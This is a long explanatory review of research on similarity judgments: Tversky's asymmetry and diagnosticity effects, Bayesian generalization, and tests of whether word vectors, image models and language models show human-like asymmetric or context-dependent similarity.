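This is a version of Tversky's ratio model in which the groups are the features and each has weight P(h)/|h|. The distinctive features of the known item count in full, and those of the other item don't count. Tversky assumed that both shared and distinctive features matter, and the Bayesian theory gives a reason why they do.

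The size principle also helps to fix the weights, since a feature should count for more if fewer things have it. A statistical analysis of people's similarity ratings for the digits 0 to 9 offers some support. It found eight groups, such as {2, 4, 8} and the odd numbers, and the smaller groups tended to contribute more to similarity (a correlation of −0.83). The effect grows with the number of examples. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, ten are multiples of ten and fifty are even, so after the single example 60, the size principle favours "multiples of ten" over "even numbers" by 5 to 1. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, the ratio is 5⁴, or 625, to 1.

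Gentner (2002) objects in *Exhuming similarity* that Tenenbaum and Griffiths's theory predicts the wrong direction of asymmetry. They equate the similarity of y to x with the probability of generalizing from x to y. This makes the similarity of North Korea to China 0.22 and the similarity of China to North Korea 0.29, but Tversky found the second to be lower. In the ratio model's terms, their formula has α = 0 and β = 1, but the focusing hypothesis requires α to be greater than β.

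The weight of the shared groups is the same in both directions, so whatever numbers the example uses, the result is higher when the referent has less total weight. To get Tversky's asymmetry, China's groups would have to weigh less in total than North Korea's, which is hard to reconcile with China being the more salient country.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths had allowed that similarity might depend on generalization in either direction or on some mixture. Using the opposite direction gives the right order, but the theory then no longer explains the direction, since someone has to choose it to fit the ratings. The original choice is also more natural, because a speaker who says that North Korea is like China usually invites the listener to apply knowledge of China to North Korea. *Some specifics about generalization* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001), a response to critics, discusses how similarity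 relates to generalization and outlines variants of the theory for other findings. Gentner's objection would be decisive if the asymmetry in ratings were large and reliable, but Aguilar and Medin found it hard to reproduce, so the objection is a serious problem but not a refutation.

Gentner also doubts that rarity explains why relations matter so much. Nineteen people judged whether "blacksmith repairing horseshoe" was more similar to "blacksmith having lunch" or "electrician repairing heater". Fifteen chose the electrician, although repairing is common and blacksmiths are rare. One set of three phrases is weak evidence, but Gentner adds that the importance of relations depends on the task. Relations dominate when people compare two things in front of them, while shared objects matter more when one thing reminds people of another, so a single set of weights can't produce both results.

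An experiment by Lance Rips, which Medin and colleagues describe, raises a further difficulty. People imagined an object three inches across and judged it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because pizzas vary in size and coins don't. If similarity were just the probability of belonging to the same group, the two answers should agree. Similarity could still partly depend on generalization, but this milder claim leaves the rest of similarity unexplained.

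Goodman's problem arises again in choosing the priors. "All multiples of ten except 20 and 70" is a smaller group than "all multiples of ten", so the size principle gives it a higher likelihood. After the four examples above, its likelihood is higher by a factor of (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4. People ignore it because it seems absurd even before they see the examples, and the theory represents this by giving it a very low prior. Tenenbaum and Griffiths acknowledge that their analysis doesn't determine the priors. Lee (2001), in *Extending Bayesian concept learning to deal with representational complexity and adaptation*, calls for measures of complexity to constrain the choice of hypotheses. Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, instead build the list of hypotheses by unsupervised learning, which finds structure in unlabelled data. Gentner suggests that comparison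 could supply the hypotheses, in which case the Bayesian and process answers would complement each other.

### Weights in a trained network

In a neural network, the known possible sources of the weights are the input encoding, the architecture, the training data and the objective (the quantity that training raises or lowers). The example of the two swans and the duckling shows how much the encoding alone can affect what counts as similar.

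Take the simplest possible network, which multiplies each input number by a connection strength and adds the results. Code white, big and matched as 1 and their opposites as −1. As before, a bird is matched if it is white and big or grey and small. The strengths start at zero, and training adjusts them in small steps until swan A, which is white and big, gets an output of 1. The network has seen no other bird. Its outputs for the white, small swan B and the grey, small duckling are:

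| Inputs | Swan B | Duckling |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and size | 0 | −1 |
| Colour and matching | 0 | 0 |
| Size and matching | −1 | 0 |
| Colour (coded as 2 or −2) and size | 0.6 | −1 |

Each output is the bird's dot product with swan A, divided by A's squared length. In the first row, the network treats B as more similar to A than the duckling is, and in the third row it treats the duckling as more similar. All four networks were taught the same lesson about the same bird. Doubling the colour values is enough to make the lesson carry over to the other white bird.

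Larger networks compute their own internal vectors, so their training data and objective can have the same effect as the doubling here. A network that learns to sort birds by colour will tend to place white and grey birds further apart than big and small ones. Shared training may also explain why the language models that Schiekiera and colleagues studied had such similar vectors. Part of the process answer also applies to language models, because the item that a question names first affects the model's vector for the second.

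Goodman could accept all this and say that the encoding, the data and the objective explain the outputs, and that similarity is only a by-product. Medin and Gregory Murphy took a position close to this in 1985, when they described similarity as at least as much a consequence as a cause of the coherence of concepts. But similarities produced by training can still affect the output. A researcher can test this in a network by changing only an item's internal vector and checking whether the output follows the change in similarity.

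The result could favour either side. Suppose the output depends only on colour. Moving a bird's vector along the size dimension then changes its cosine with swan A but not the output. "The network treated B like A because they are similar" would then mean only that both are white, which supports Goodman's view. In the last row of the table, the output depends on both colour and size, in the ratio in which they are coded. No single shared property can replace "similar" there, although an explanation still has to state the ratio.

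## Whether models' similarities are asymmetric

If training determines what a network treats as similar, a network trained on human writing may have picked up human asymmetries too. Researchers have found asymmetries in several older models using measures that can differ by direction, such as the probability of one word given another. But those asymmetries depend heavily on how common the words are. Researchers have also asked language models to rate similarity, as Tversky asked people. The evidence for asymmetry in those ratings is weak, and nearly all of it comes from one study of models that are now old.

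### Word vectors and word association

The first tests used word association. *Topics in Semantic Representation* (Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, 2007) analysed a large collection of people's replies to cue words. It counted two words as associated if anyone had given one in reply to the other, which produced 45,063 pairs. In 86% of these pairs, the reply was at least ten times more likely in one direction. For example, people often reply "beer" to "keg" but rarely "keg" to "beer". The 86% figure overstates the asymmetry, since a pair can count if a few people gave the reply in one direction and nobody gave it in the other.

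A cosine can't predict any of these asymmetries, so Griffiths and colleagues turned to a topic model. It treats a text as a mixture of topics, each of which makes some words more likely than others. The probability of replying with word w₂ to cue w₁ is

P(w₂ | w₁) = Σ P(w₂ | z) P(z | w₁), summed over every topic z

Suppose two topics, parties and cooking, are equally common. "Beer" makes up 5% of the words in both, while "keg" makes up 1% of the words in parties and none in cooking. If the cue is "keg", the topic must be parties, so the probability of "beer" is 0.05. If the cue is "beer", the topic is parties only half the time, so the probability of "keg" is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, ten times lower.

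The topic model predicted the right direction for 79.77% of the strongly asymmetric pairs. Always guessing that people reply with the more common word was right for 79.35%, and the difference could easily be chance. The results are close because, by Bayes' rule, the ratio between the model's probabilities for a pair in each direction equals the ratio between the two words' overall probabilities in the model. In the example, "beer" makes up 5% of all words and "keg" 0.5%, so the model is ten times as likely to reply "beer" to "keg" as "keg" to "beer", however much the two words' topics overlap.

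Griffiths and colleagues compare their explanation to Tversky's, because common words occur in many topics just as prominent countries have many features. The comparison is fair, but the doubt about "leopard" and "tiger" applies here too, since a common word may come to mind easily regardless of how similar it is to the cue.

In *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017) ran a similar test on word2vec and GloVe, two then-popular methods of learning word vectors. They turned dot products into probabilities with a softmax and divided the probability in one direction by the probability in the other. They then correlated these ratios with the ratios from people's replies, using the 7,096 pairs with replies in both directions. The best correlation was 0.20 for word2vec and 0.48 for GloVe. The older topic model reached 0.49, although it had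 learned from 8 million words and GloVe from about 6 billion.

These asymmetries also come from properties of each word on its own. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the two words' dot product, leaving a ratio that depends on how many close neighbours each word has.

Nematzadeh and colleagues concluded that word vectors can't predict asymmetric relations, which seems too strong given GloVe's 0.48. Their argument about the triangle inequality was better. People associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but hardly ever "asteroid" with "buckle". In the vector models, when the first two links were very strong, the third was never weak, even with the softmax.

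Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, extended the test to BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts hidden words. They measured asymmetry by the log asymmetry ratio:

LAR(a; b) = log P(b | a) − log P(a | b)

It is positive if a brings b to mind more readily than b brings a to mind, and zero if there is no asymmetry. In the human data, the ratio was strongly positive on average when b was a category that included a, and close to zero for opposites. To see how well each model matched people, Zhang and colleagues correlated its ratios with the human ones in three collections of associations:

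| Model | Edinburgh | Florida | Small World of Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, one vector per word | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| word2vec, two vectors per word | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| GloVe | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| BERT-base | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| BERT-large | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

For the largest group of pairs, the human collections correlated with one another at only 0.59 to 0.68, so BERT-large was fairly close to the best score one could expect. Word2vec improved greatly when it kept both vectors it learns for each word.

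BERT's result has the same weakness as the topic model's. To estimate P(b | a), Zhang and colleagues took the Wikipedia paragraphs that contain both words, hid b, and added up the probabilities BERT gave it. They then divided by the number of paragraphs that contain a. Suppose "ellipse" occurs in 1,000 paragraphs, "circle" in 10,000, and both in 200, and BERT always gives the hidden word a probability of 0.5. Then P(circle | ellipse) is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1 and P(ellipse | circle) is 100 / 10,000 = 0.01. Since BERT's probabilities are the same for both words, the whole asymmetry comes from the paragraph counts. Including word frequency as a baseline would have shown how much BERT contributed.

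BERT also did poorly when Zhang and colleagues used the same probabilities to predict symmetric ratings. On MEN, a set of 3,000 word pairs that people rated for relatedness, the correlation was 0.26 for BERT-base and 0.74 for word2vec. The measure is probably at fault, because *Rethinking Word Similarity* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) got 0.59 on MEN using plain cosines between averaged BERT vectors. Results from a measure that captures similarity this badly are weak evidence about whether a model's similarities are asymmetric.

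Zhou and colleagues proposed a different measure, inspired by Tversky. They trained a classifier to identify a word from the vector BERT computes for it in a sentence. The similarity of "burgundy" to "red" is the probability that the classifier labels a vector for "burgundy" as "red". These probabilities predicted human ratings somewhat better than cosines, with correlations of 0.66 versus 0.59 on MEN and 0.44 versus 0.39 on SimLex.

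The classifier's scores can be asymmetric: it mistook "cat" for "animal" more readily than "animal" for "cat". This is only one example, and the benchmarks have a single rating for each pair, so they can't be used to test whether the classifier's asymmetries match people's. If "animal" appeared more often than "cat" in the training sentences, the classifier would also lean towards "animal" when unsure, so the asymmetry could again be an effect of frequency.

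Researchers could repeat the association test on somewhat newer models with *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024), a collection of models' replies to cue words. According to *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), the collection covers about 10,500 cues each for Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers should first check how much word frequency explains any asymmetry.

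### Image vectors fitted to people's choices

Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, looked for asymmetry in judgments of 208 photographs of birds. People had seen a query image and chosen which reference images were most like it, which gave 112,784 comparisons of two references with a query. Attarian and colleagues took each image's vector from VGG16, an image classifier, and scored the similarity of query q and reference r as

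s(q, r) = qᵀWr

Here W is a table of weights, one for each pairing of an entry in the query's vector with an entry in the reference's. If W has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score s is the ordinary dot product. Suppose the vectors have two entries, and the weight for pairing the query's first entry with the reference's second is changed from 0 to 0.5. Then s is 0.5 if (1, 0) is the query and (0, 1) is the reference, but 0 if they swap roles.

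The plain dot product predicted 67.8% of people's choices, an earlier method that only rescales the entries predicted 78.0%, and the best model predicted 90.3%. Only part of this gain came from asymmetry, because a symmetric W that combined different entries already did better than rescaling. Allowing W to be asymmetric improved the predictions further, but Attarian and colleagues show this improvement only in a graph and give no figure for it. All the models did worse on images not used in training, but their ranking stayed the same.

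Even the last gain may not be due entirely to asymmetry. The symmetric version had to have the form W = VᵀV, under which no image can have a negative similarity to itself. Symmetry alone doesn't require this, and the asymmetric version dropped both restrictions. A fairer comparison would use a symmetric W with no other restriction. An asymmetric W can also capture the fact that some photographs are chosen more often whatever the query is, perhaps because they are clearer. That would be an item bias like those in Holman's formula.

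This experiment provides more evidence about people than about the image model. VGG16 supplied the vectors describing the birds, but Attarian and colleagues fitted W to human choices, so an asymmetry in W suggests that people treat the query and the reference differently.

### Ratings from language models

Uprety and colleagues tested language models more directly by asking them about the 21 pairs of countries from Tversky and Gati's study. They used eight models, including Mistral 7B, several Llama models and GPT-4, with three wordings and four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are). This gave 96 combinations, and a combination had to meet two criteria to count as human-like:

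- When the model saw one order at a time, its ratings were higher on average with the less prominent country first, by a one-sided test at the 5% level.
- When the model saw both orders in one prompt, its two ratings didn't differ significantly.

The text reports nine combinations that met both criteria, but the table lists only eight. If the models had no asymmetry and the combinations were independent, about five of the 96 would pass the first test by chance. Eight or more would pass about 11% of the time, and nine or more about 5% of the time. The combinations aren't independent, since the same model answers the same questions at several temperatures, so chance passes are more likely to cluster. But some combinations may have passed the first test and failed the second, so the count could understate the asymmetry.

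Even so, the number is far lower than an effect as large as people's would produce. A model with an asymmetry as strong as the one in Tversky and Gati's data, relative to the variation between pairs, would pass the first test nearly nine times in ten. GPT-4 met both criteria in one of its twelve combinations, and Llama 3 8B did so in two.

The wording of the questions gives another reason for doubt. Tversky's theory predicts no asymmetry for the non-directional question "how similar are A and B?", yet 3 of the 32 combinations that used it are in the table, about the same rate as for the two directional wordings (5 of 64). This suggests that the order of the names, or chance, mattered more than which country was the subject.

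The second criterion is a questionable standard of human behaviour. Uprety and colleagues assumed that most people would give identical ratings if they saw both orders together. But in the experiments that failed to reproduce Tversky's result when separate groups rated the two orders, an asymmetry appeared only when each person rated both. A model that behaved like those people could have failed the criterion. Llama 2 70B met it with a p-value of 0.051, but a nonsignificant difference doesn't establish symmetry.

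No one seems to have published a repetition of this test on models from 2025 or 2026. Ku and colleagues' 2025 review discusses several studies of models' similarity judgments but cites only Uprety and colleagues on the effects of order. A repetition would be useful because the tested models are several generations old, and it would be inexpensive.

The closest recent study is *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026), which asked seven models, including Claude 5 Sonnet and three versions of GPT-5.6, to rate from 0 to 100 how similar a document was to a copy with one altered sentence. When the altered sentence was in the first half of the document, GPT-4o's scores were up to 5.3 points lower and Gemma 4's up to 6.0 points lower. For the other models, the difference was at most about one point. The study varied the position of the altered sentence but not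 which document came first, so it doesn't test symmetry.

The study by Aksoy and colleagues does bear on minimality, because Gemma gave identical documents a score of 100 more than 99% of the time when asked for a rating directly. It also shows that an effect of position can be fragile. Gemma's 6.0-point difference fell to 0.9 when the researchers removed the description of what different scores meant from the prompt.

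### Position bias, memorized pairs and training for consistency

Even if a newer model did rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea, one would still have to rule out explanations that have little to do with similarity. The best documented is position bias, a tendency to favour whatever comes first or second in a prompt. Researchers have mostly studied it in models that judge which of two texts is better. In *LCES* (2025), Mistral 7B changed its verdict on 51.4% of pairs of student essays when the order was reversed, about as often as if it had chosen at random. Larger models such as GPT-4o were more consistent.

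Position bias persists in newer models and varies between them. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight models as judges of advertising in chatbot answers, and most tended to favour the second version they saw. Llama 4 Maverick tended to favour the first, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), one model favoured the second position in all three tasks, while another's bias changed direction from task to task.

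This kind of bias affects triplet tasks. If a model tends to pick the second option when unsure, it may pick the lion when asked whether a leopard is more similar to a tiger or a lion, and the tiger when the options are swapped. Averaging over both orders would remove most of this bias.

The bias works differently in ratings of a single pair. A preference for the first position can't create an asymmetry, because each version of the question puts one of the countries first. However, a model might give more weight to the first country's features. It would then rate the two countries as less similar when China comes first, because China has many distinctive features. Tversky's focusing hypothesis predicts the same asymmetry, but attributes it to the country's role as subject instead of word order. In English the subject usually comes first, as in "how similar is China to North Korea?"

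Ratings can also depend on the order in which a prompt asks for them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) asked models to score a text on several criteria in one prompt, and the order of the criteria affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. If a prompt asks how similar country A is to country B and then how similar B is to A, the two ratings might therefore differ because of their order rather than the countries. If a study always asked first how similar the less prominent country is to the more prominent one, a model that tended to give lower second ratings would appear to show Tversky's asymmetry.

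A second problem is that models may have memorized the pairs. North Korea and China are the standard example in the literature on asymmetric similarity, and a language model's training data probably include many discussions of the pair, along with the explanation for the asymmetry. The model's rating could reflect those descriptions of the experiment. Uprety and colleagues used the original 21 pairs, so even a strong result would have been open to this objection.

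Conversely, training can hide an asymmetry. Developers have good reasons to want consistent answers. For example, Uprety and colleagues note that a shopping assistant should give the same answer whether a customer asks if phone A is like phone B or if B is like A. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the effect of order on models that rank or score items, including training them on shuffled lists, penalizing them for giving different answers to reordered versions of the same input, and restricting the network so that the items can't affect one another. These methods may make a model's ratings symmetric when they would otherwise have been asymmetric. A model that reasons before it answers could also conclude that similarity should be symmetric and adjust its rating to match.

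A coarse scale can also hide an asymmetry. Aksoy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o's scores in one condition were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76, the boundaries of the score bands in the prompt. Suppose a model rates the similarity of two countries from 0 to 20 but gives only the answers 10 and 15 any probability. Their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 when the countries are in one order, and 0.7 and 0.3 in the other. If the model always gives the more probable answer, its rating will be 10 in both orders. But the average ratings implied by the probabilities are 12 and 11.5, and that half-point difference may be about as large as the effect in people. Researchers should use these probabilities where a model's developer makes them available.

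### A test that separates the explanations

An effect of order on a model's ratings doesn't by itself show that its similarities are asymmetric, because many irrelevant changes to a prompt also change ratings. In Tversky's theory, people judge a less prominent item to be more similar to a more prominent one than the reverse, and this gap grows with the difference in prominence. Researchers should test for this pattern with pairs of items that the model has not read about together, using several paraphrases of the question.

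The paraphrases should also separate the subject from the item that comes first. "Taking China as the standard, how similar to it is North Korea?" names China first but keeps it as the referent. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Gap grows with difference in prominence? | Appears with new items? | Keeps its direction when the referent comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
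| More weight on the subject (Tversky) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More weight on whichever item comes first | Yes | Yes | No, it reverses |
| Memory of the published pairs | Only for those pairs | No | Possibly |
| General sensitivity to wording | No | Yes, in no consistent direction | No |

Researchers could control prominence by using invented items, which the model can't have read about. A prompt could give twelve facts about one fictional island and four about another, with three facts true of both. Half of the prompts would swap the islands' names, so that neither name always belonged to the better-known island, and half would swap the order of the descriptions. But a few facts in a prompt may not make an island prominent the way years of news make China prominent, so the test should also include unfamiliar pairs of real places.

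Using more pairs also lets a study detect smaller asymmetries. Suppose the change in rating from swapping two names has a standard deviation of 2 points across pairs. A study with 21 pairs would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average asymmetry of about 1.1 points, while 1,000 pairs would give the same chance of detecting one of about 0.16 points. A model can quickly rate 1,000 pairs in both orders, with each question in a fresh conversation.

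A model's ratings would support a human-like asymmetry if they showed the pattern in the table's first row and the gap disappeared when the question asked how similar two things are to each other. People would have to rate a sample of the same pairs, because the human effect is too unreliable to assume. If the model's average gap were so close to zero that the human value lay well outside the margin of error, its ratings would lack the human asymmetry. Researchers could then check whether training for consistency had removed it by giving the same questions to an earlier version of the model, from before that training. An asymmetry present only in the earlier version would mean that the model had learned it from text and later learned not to express it.

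## Whether context changes similarity in people and in models

Changing which other countries people can see is a larger change of context than swapping the names of two countries. Tversky argued that it changes similarity itself, so that Austria is more like Sweden when Poland is among the alternatives than when Norway is. But another possible explanation seems to account for much of what he found in his experiments. It is harder to ask whether context changes similarity in AI models, because context can change a model's vectors, the function that compares them, or only the final choice.

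### Tversky's faces and countries

According to Tversky, a feature's weight depends on its intensity and its diagnostic value. Intensity, such as the brightness of a light, stays much the same from one comparison to the next, while diagnostic value depends on how well the feature sorts the items in view into groups. In a set of real animals, being real has no diagnostic value because every animal has that feature. If someone adds a centaur and a mermaid, the feature separates the real animals from the legendary ones, and the real ones should seem more alike, which is called the diagnosticity effect.

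Tversky tested it with drawings of faces. People saw a face with a neutral expression and chose the most similar of three others, which included a frowning face and a smiling face. The third was a second smiling face for one group of 50 people and a second frowning face for another. Different participants sorted the four faces into two pairs. They usually paired the neutral face with the frowning one when the other two faces smiled, and with the smiling one when the other two frowned. The similarity choices followed these groupings, as did choices about countries:

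| Target | Extra option | Chose a fixed option | Chose the extra option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | Smiling face | Frowning 44%, smiling 42% | 14% |
| Neutral face | Frowning face | Frowning 12%, smiling 80% | 8% |
| Austria | Poland | Sweden 49%, Hungary 36% | 15% |
| Austria | Norway | Sweden 14%, Hungary 60% | 26% |

Austria was the target in one of 20 matched pairs of country sets. Choices moved in the predicted direction by an average of 9 percentage points across all 20 pairs, so the shifts for Sweden (35 points) and Hungary (24 points) are well above average.

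Tversky also found a context effect in ratings. People rated neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland or Brazil and Uruguay, as more similar on average when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from the same continent. Tversky's explanation was that "European" helps to sort the countries only in the mixed list. The evidence is borderline, since the result (t(15) = 2.11) reaches the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test.

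### How substitution produces the same pattern

Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995, *Comparison and choice*) pointed out that the choices could shift even if nobody's sense of similarity changed. Suppose 50 of 100 people find the neutral face closer to a frown, and the other 50 find it closer to a smile. When there are two smiling faces, the first 50 all choose the frowning face, and the other 50 split evenly between the smiling ones. When there are two frowning faces, the first 50 split evenly between them, and the other 50 all choose the smiling face. The original frowning face therefore drops from 50% to 25%, and the original smiling face rises from 25% to 50%. This substitution effect can occur whenever people choose one of several options, including one of several chatbot responses.

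Substitution requires some variation in how people compare the faces. If everyone had the same fixed similarities and chose by the softmax formula, the extra face would take the same proportion of choices from each of the others, so the ratio of frowning to smiling choices would be the same in both sets. In Tversky's data it went from 44:42 to 12:80, which counts against that model whichever explanation is right.

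If substitution is the only effect, people who pick the frowning face over two smiles find a frown closer, and people who pick the smiling face over two frowns find a smile closer. The two percentages therefore can't add up to more than 100, except by chance. Medin and colleagues applied this test to three examples. Only the Austria example exceeds 100%, with 49% for Sweden and 60% for Hungary, or 109% in total. A set with Israel as the target totals 84%, and a set from another study, in which people compared billboards with paintings and warts, totals 98%.

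With only 35 people in each group, the Austrian total has a standard error of about 12 points, so it is not the unambiguous evidence of diagnosticity that Medin and colleagues took it to be. The results for the faces are stronger evidence. Their total is 44% + 80% = 124%, with a standard error of about 9 points, so substitution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The test could also miss a small diagnosticity effect, because the total can stay below 100% even when there is one.

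### Replications that used rankings

A better test is to have people rank all three options. In the example of 100 people, 50 rank the frowning face above the original smiling face whichever extra face they see. Substitution changes which face people rank first, but not the order in which they rank these two. If the extra face changes that order, substitution can't be the only cause.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated both of Tversky's experiments with Dutch students and American online workers. They published their plans in advance, and asked people first to choose and then to rank. The table gives the average shift in the direction that Tversky predicted, in percentage points:

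| Items and participants | Number of people | Shift in choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Dutch students | 254 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces, American workers | 202 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Countries, Dutch students | 198 | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries, American workers | 201 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Evers and Lakens give the average effect on choices as 4.75%, although a simple average of the four rows is about 7%. Their meta-analysis found a small but statistically significant effect on choices (d = 0.23, in standard deviations). The effect on rankings was 0.09, which was not significant (margin of error from −0.07 to 0.25).

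The results differed between countries and faces, which these averages don't show. For countries, choices shifted but rankings didn't, as substitution predicts. The ranking data also make an average effect above about 4 points unlikely. For faces, substitution explains very little. The American workers' rankings shifted almost as much as their choices, while the Dutch students showed no effect on either measure.

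In the two face studies combined, 40.6% of people ranked the frowning face above the smiling one when the extra face smiled, and 34.8% did so when it frowned. The difference is 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. That is far below Tversky's 32 and 38 points, but too imprecise to rule out an effect. Evers and Lakens suggest that diagnosticity may occur only when people can see the relevant features and don't have to recall them.

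Other results are mixed. Evers and Lakens mention two unpublished classroom replications, with 219 students between them, in which the trend was opposite to the prediction. Medin and colleagues describe a ranking experiment with geometric figures in which participants ranked the option that Tversky's theory favours higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, in preliminary data people also tended to pick that option when asked which was *least* similar to the target. People who need a reason for a choice may pick whatever stands out.

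### Context effects with better support

Stronger evidence comes from choices between only two options, where an extra option can't split the vote. Suppose that three shapes differ from a standard shape in angle, size and colour by these amounts:

| Shape | Angle | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each shape has a total difference of 3, so a fixed distance that adds up the three differences makes them equally similar to the standard. But someone who chooses by the dimension on which two options differ most will pick B over A because of angle, C over B because of colour, and A over C because of size. No fixed set of similarities can produce this loop, even if they are asymmetric, because all three choices compare shapes with the same standard.

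Medin and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in which 58 people each made 144 choices. Twenty people chose by the largest difference more than 90 times, and four did so fewer than 54 times. If there were no loops, fewer than one person would be expected to fall outside that range. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) also reported reliable loops in *Similarity in Context*. The competing option evidently affects which dimension counts most.

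A third option can also help the option it resembles, which is called an attraction effect. Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2022), in *Context effects in similarity judgments*, proposed that attraction and diagnosticity work against each other, which would explain why diagnosticity is hard to replicate. They asked 210 people which of three spirals was closest in size to a target 7 cm across. Two of the spirals differed from the target by the same ratio, for example 10.2 cm and 4.8 cm. A third spiral 9.3 cm across took choices mainly from the 10.2 cm one, but when the third was 13.6 cm across, people chose the 10.2 cm spiral more often than the 4.8 cm one.

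Yearsley and colleagues explain both results with an extension of the model that represents concepts as subspaces. If s is the ordinary similarity, T the target and C the third option, the similarity of option A to the target becomes (leaving out the remaining option)

S(A, T; C) = s(A, T) + s(A, C) × [α s(A, T) − β s(C, T)]

When α and β are equal, C raises A's similarity to the target, T, if A is closer to T than C is, and lowers it if C is closer. The effect is greatest when A and C are alike. For example, with s(A, T) = 0.5, s(A, C) = 0.8 and α = β = 0.5, A's similarity to T falls to 0.42 if s(C, T) is 0.7 and rises to 0.58 if s(C, T) is 0.3. The model fitted the choices better than a version without context, but this shows only that context mattered.

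The study doesn't resolve the doubts about the diagnosticity effect, because Yearsley and colleagues asked people to choose instead of rank, and substitution could explain why the 9.3 cm spiral reduced choices of its neighbour. Substitution can't explain attraction. In a second experiment with lines, the same switch appeared when the third line was longer than the target but not when it was shorter. Yearsley and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Jessica Choplin and John Hummel that found attraction in similarity ratings. Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013) also found it in a perceptual task, in *Not Just for Consumers*.

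People's similarity judgments, then, depend on context whether or not the diagnosticity hypothesis is right. They change when a question names the respect in which to compare things, when a different partner brings out different features, and when the competing options change. In another example not caused by substitution, people rated black and white as more similar when red was also in view. Tversky's more specific claim that regrouping countries changes how similar they are lacks good support.

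### Context inside a network and in the comparison

In a language model, context changes the word vectors themselves, so "apple" gets a different vector in a sentence about orchards than in one about phones. But if an image model encodes each picture separately, the cosine similarity between two pictures stays the same regardless of which other pictures a person would have seen beside them.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use the words "apple", "orange" and "android" to show how context changes similarity. The odd one out is "android" when the topic is fruit, but "orange" when the topic is operating systems. A single table of pairwise similarities can't give both answers, because "apple" would have to be closer to "orange" than to "android" and also the reverse. Klindt and colleagues conclude that ratings of isolated pairs are not enough to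 judge whether people can interpret a network's features, because the other examples in view help people work out the topic.

When all three words are in one prompt, the network's vector for "android" depends on the words before it, so changing or reordering the list may alter some vectors and leave others unchanged.

### Image similarity that depends on a query

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, added context to image models that otherwise encode each picture separately. Their system receives three pictures and a fourth, the context, and predicts which of the three is the odd one out:

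1. An existing image model turns each picture into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. A learned transformation, which is the same in every context, adjusts the vectors of the three pictures and scales them to length 1.
3. A small network layer turns the vector of the context picture, c, into a table of weights, A_c.
4. The similarity of pictures i and j in that context is xᵢᵀA_c xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are their adjusted vectors.
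5. The system keeps the pair with the highest similarity and rejects the remaining picture.

Vectors with two entries, the first for animals and the second for vehicles, can illustrate how context changes similarity. In this example, a dog is (1, 0), a canoe is (0, 1) and a horse-drawn cart is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 0.6 for the dog and the cart, 0.8 for the canoe and the cart, and 0 for the dog and the canoe. The canoe and the cart are the most similar pair, so the dog is the odd one out. If a picture of a deer, as context, multiplies the animal entries' contribution by 1.5 and the vehicle entries' by 0.5, the dog and the cart score 0.9, the canoe and the cart score 0.4, and the canoe becomes the odd one out. Born and colleagues show the same reversal with real photographs.

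If A_c only rescales the entries, as it does here, it works like Nosofsky's attention weights. In general it can also stretch or shrink the space in other directions. Born and colleagues built A_c to be symmetric, so swapping two pictures within one context doesn't change their similarity. The measure can still violate minimality. In the toy example, the cart's similarity to itself is 1.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.86, which is less than its similarity to the dog.

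To train and test the system, Born and colleagues used ImageNet-HSJ, a large collection of human similarity judgments. They compared it with a version that lacked the context picture. Chance is 33.3%:

| Image model | Original vectors | Adjusted, no context | Adjusted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
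| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

The human-aligned models had already been trained on human similarity judgments. Context added between 7 and 10 percentage points in every row of the table. The abstract's figure of up to 15% is a relative gain. For example, a rise from 59.5% to 68.5% is 9 points, or about 15% of 59.5. The relative gains in the table go up to 17%.

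These gains are large, but the participants had done a different task. Each saw a query picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to the query. Born and colleagues combined the two chosen pictures with each of the six rejected ones to make six trios, treating the rejected picture as the odd one out and the query as the context. So only the system with context received the picture that people had compared the others with.

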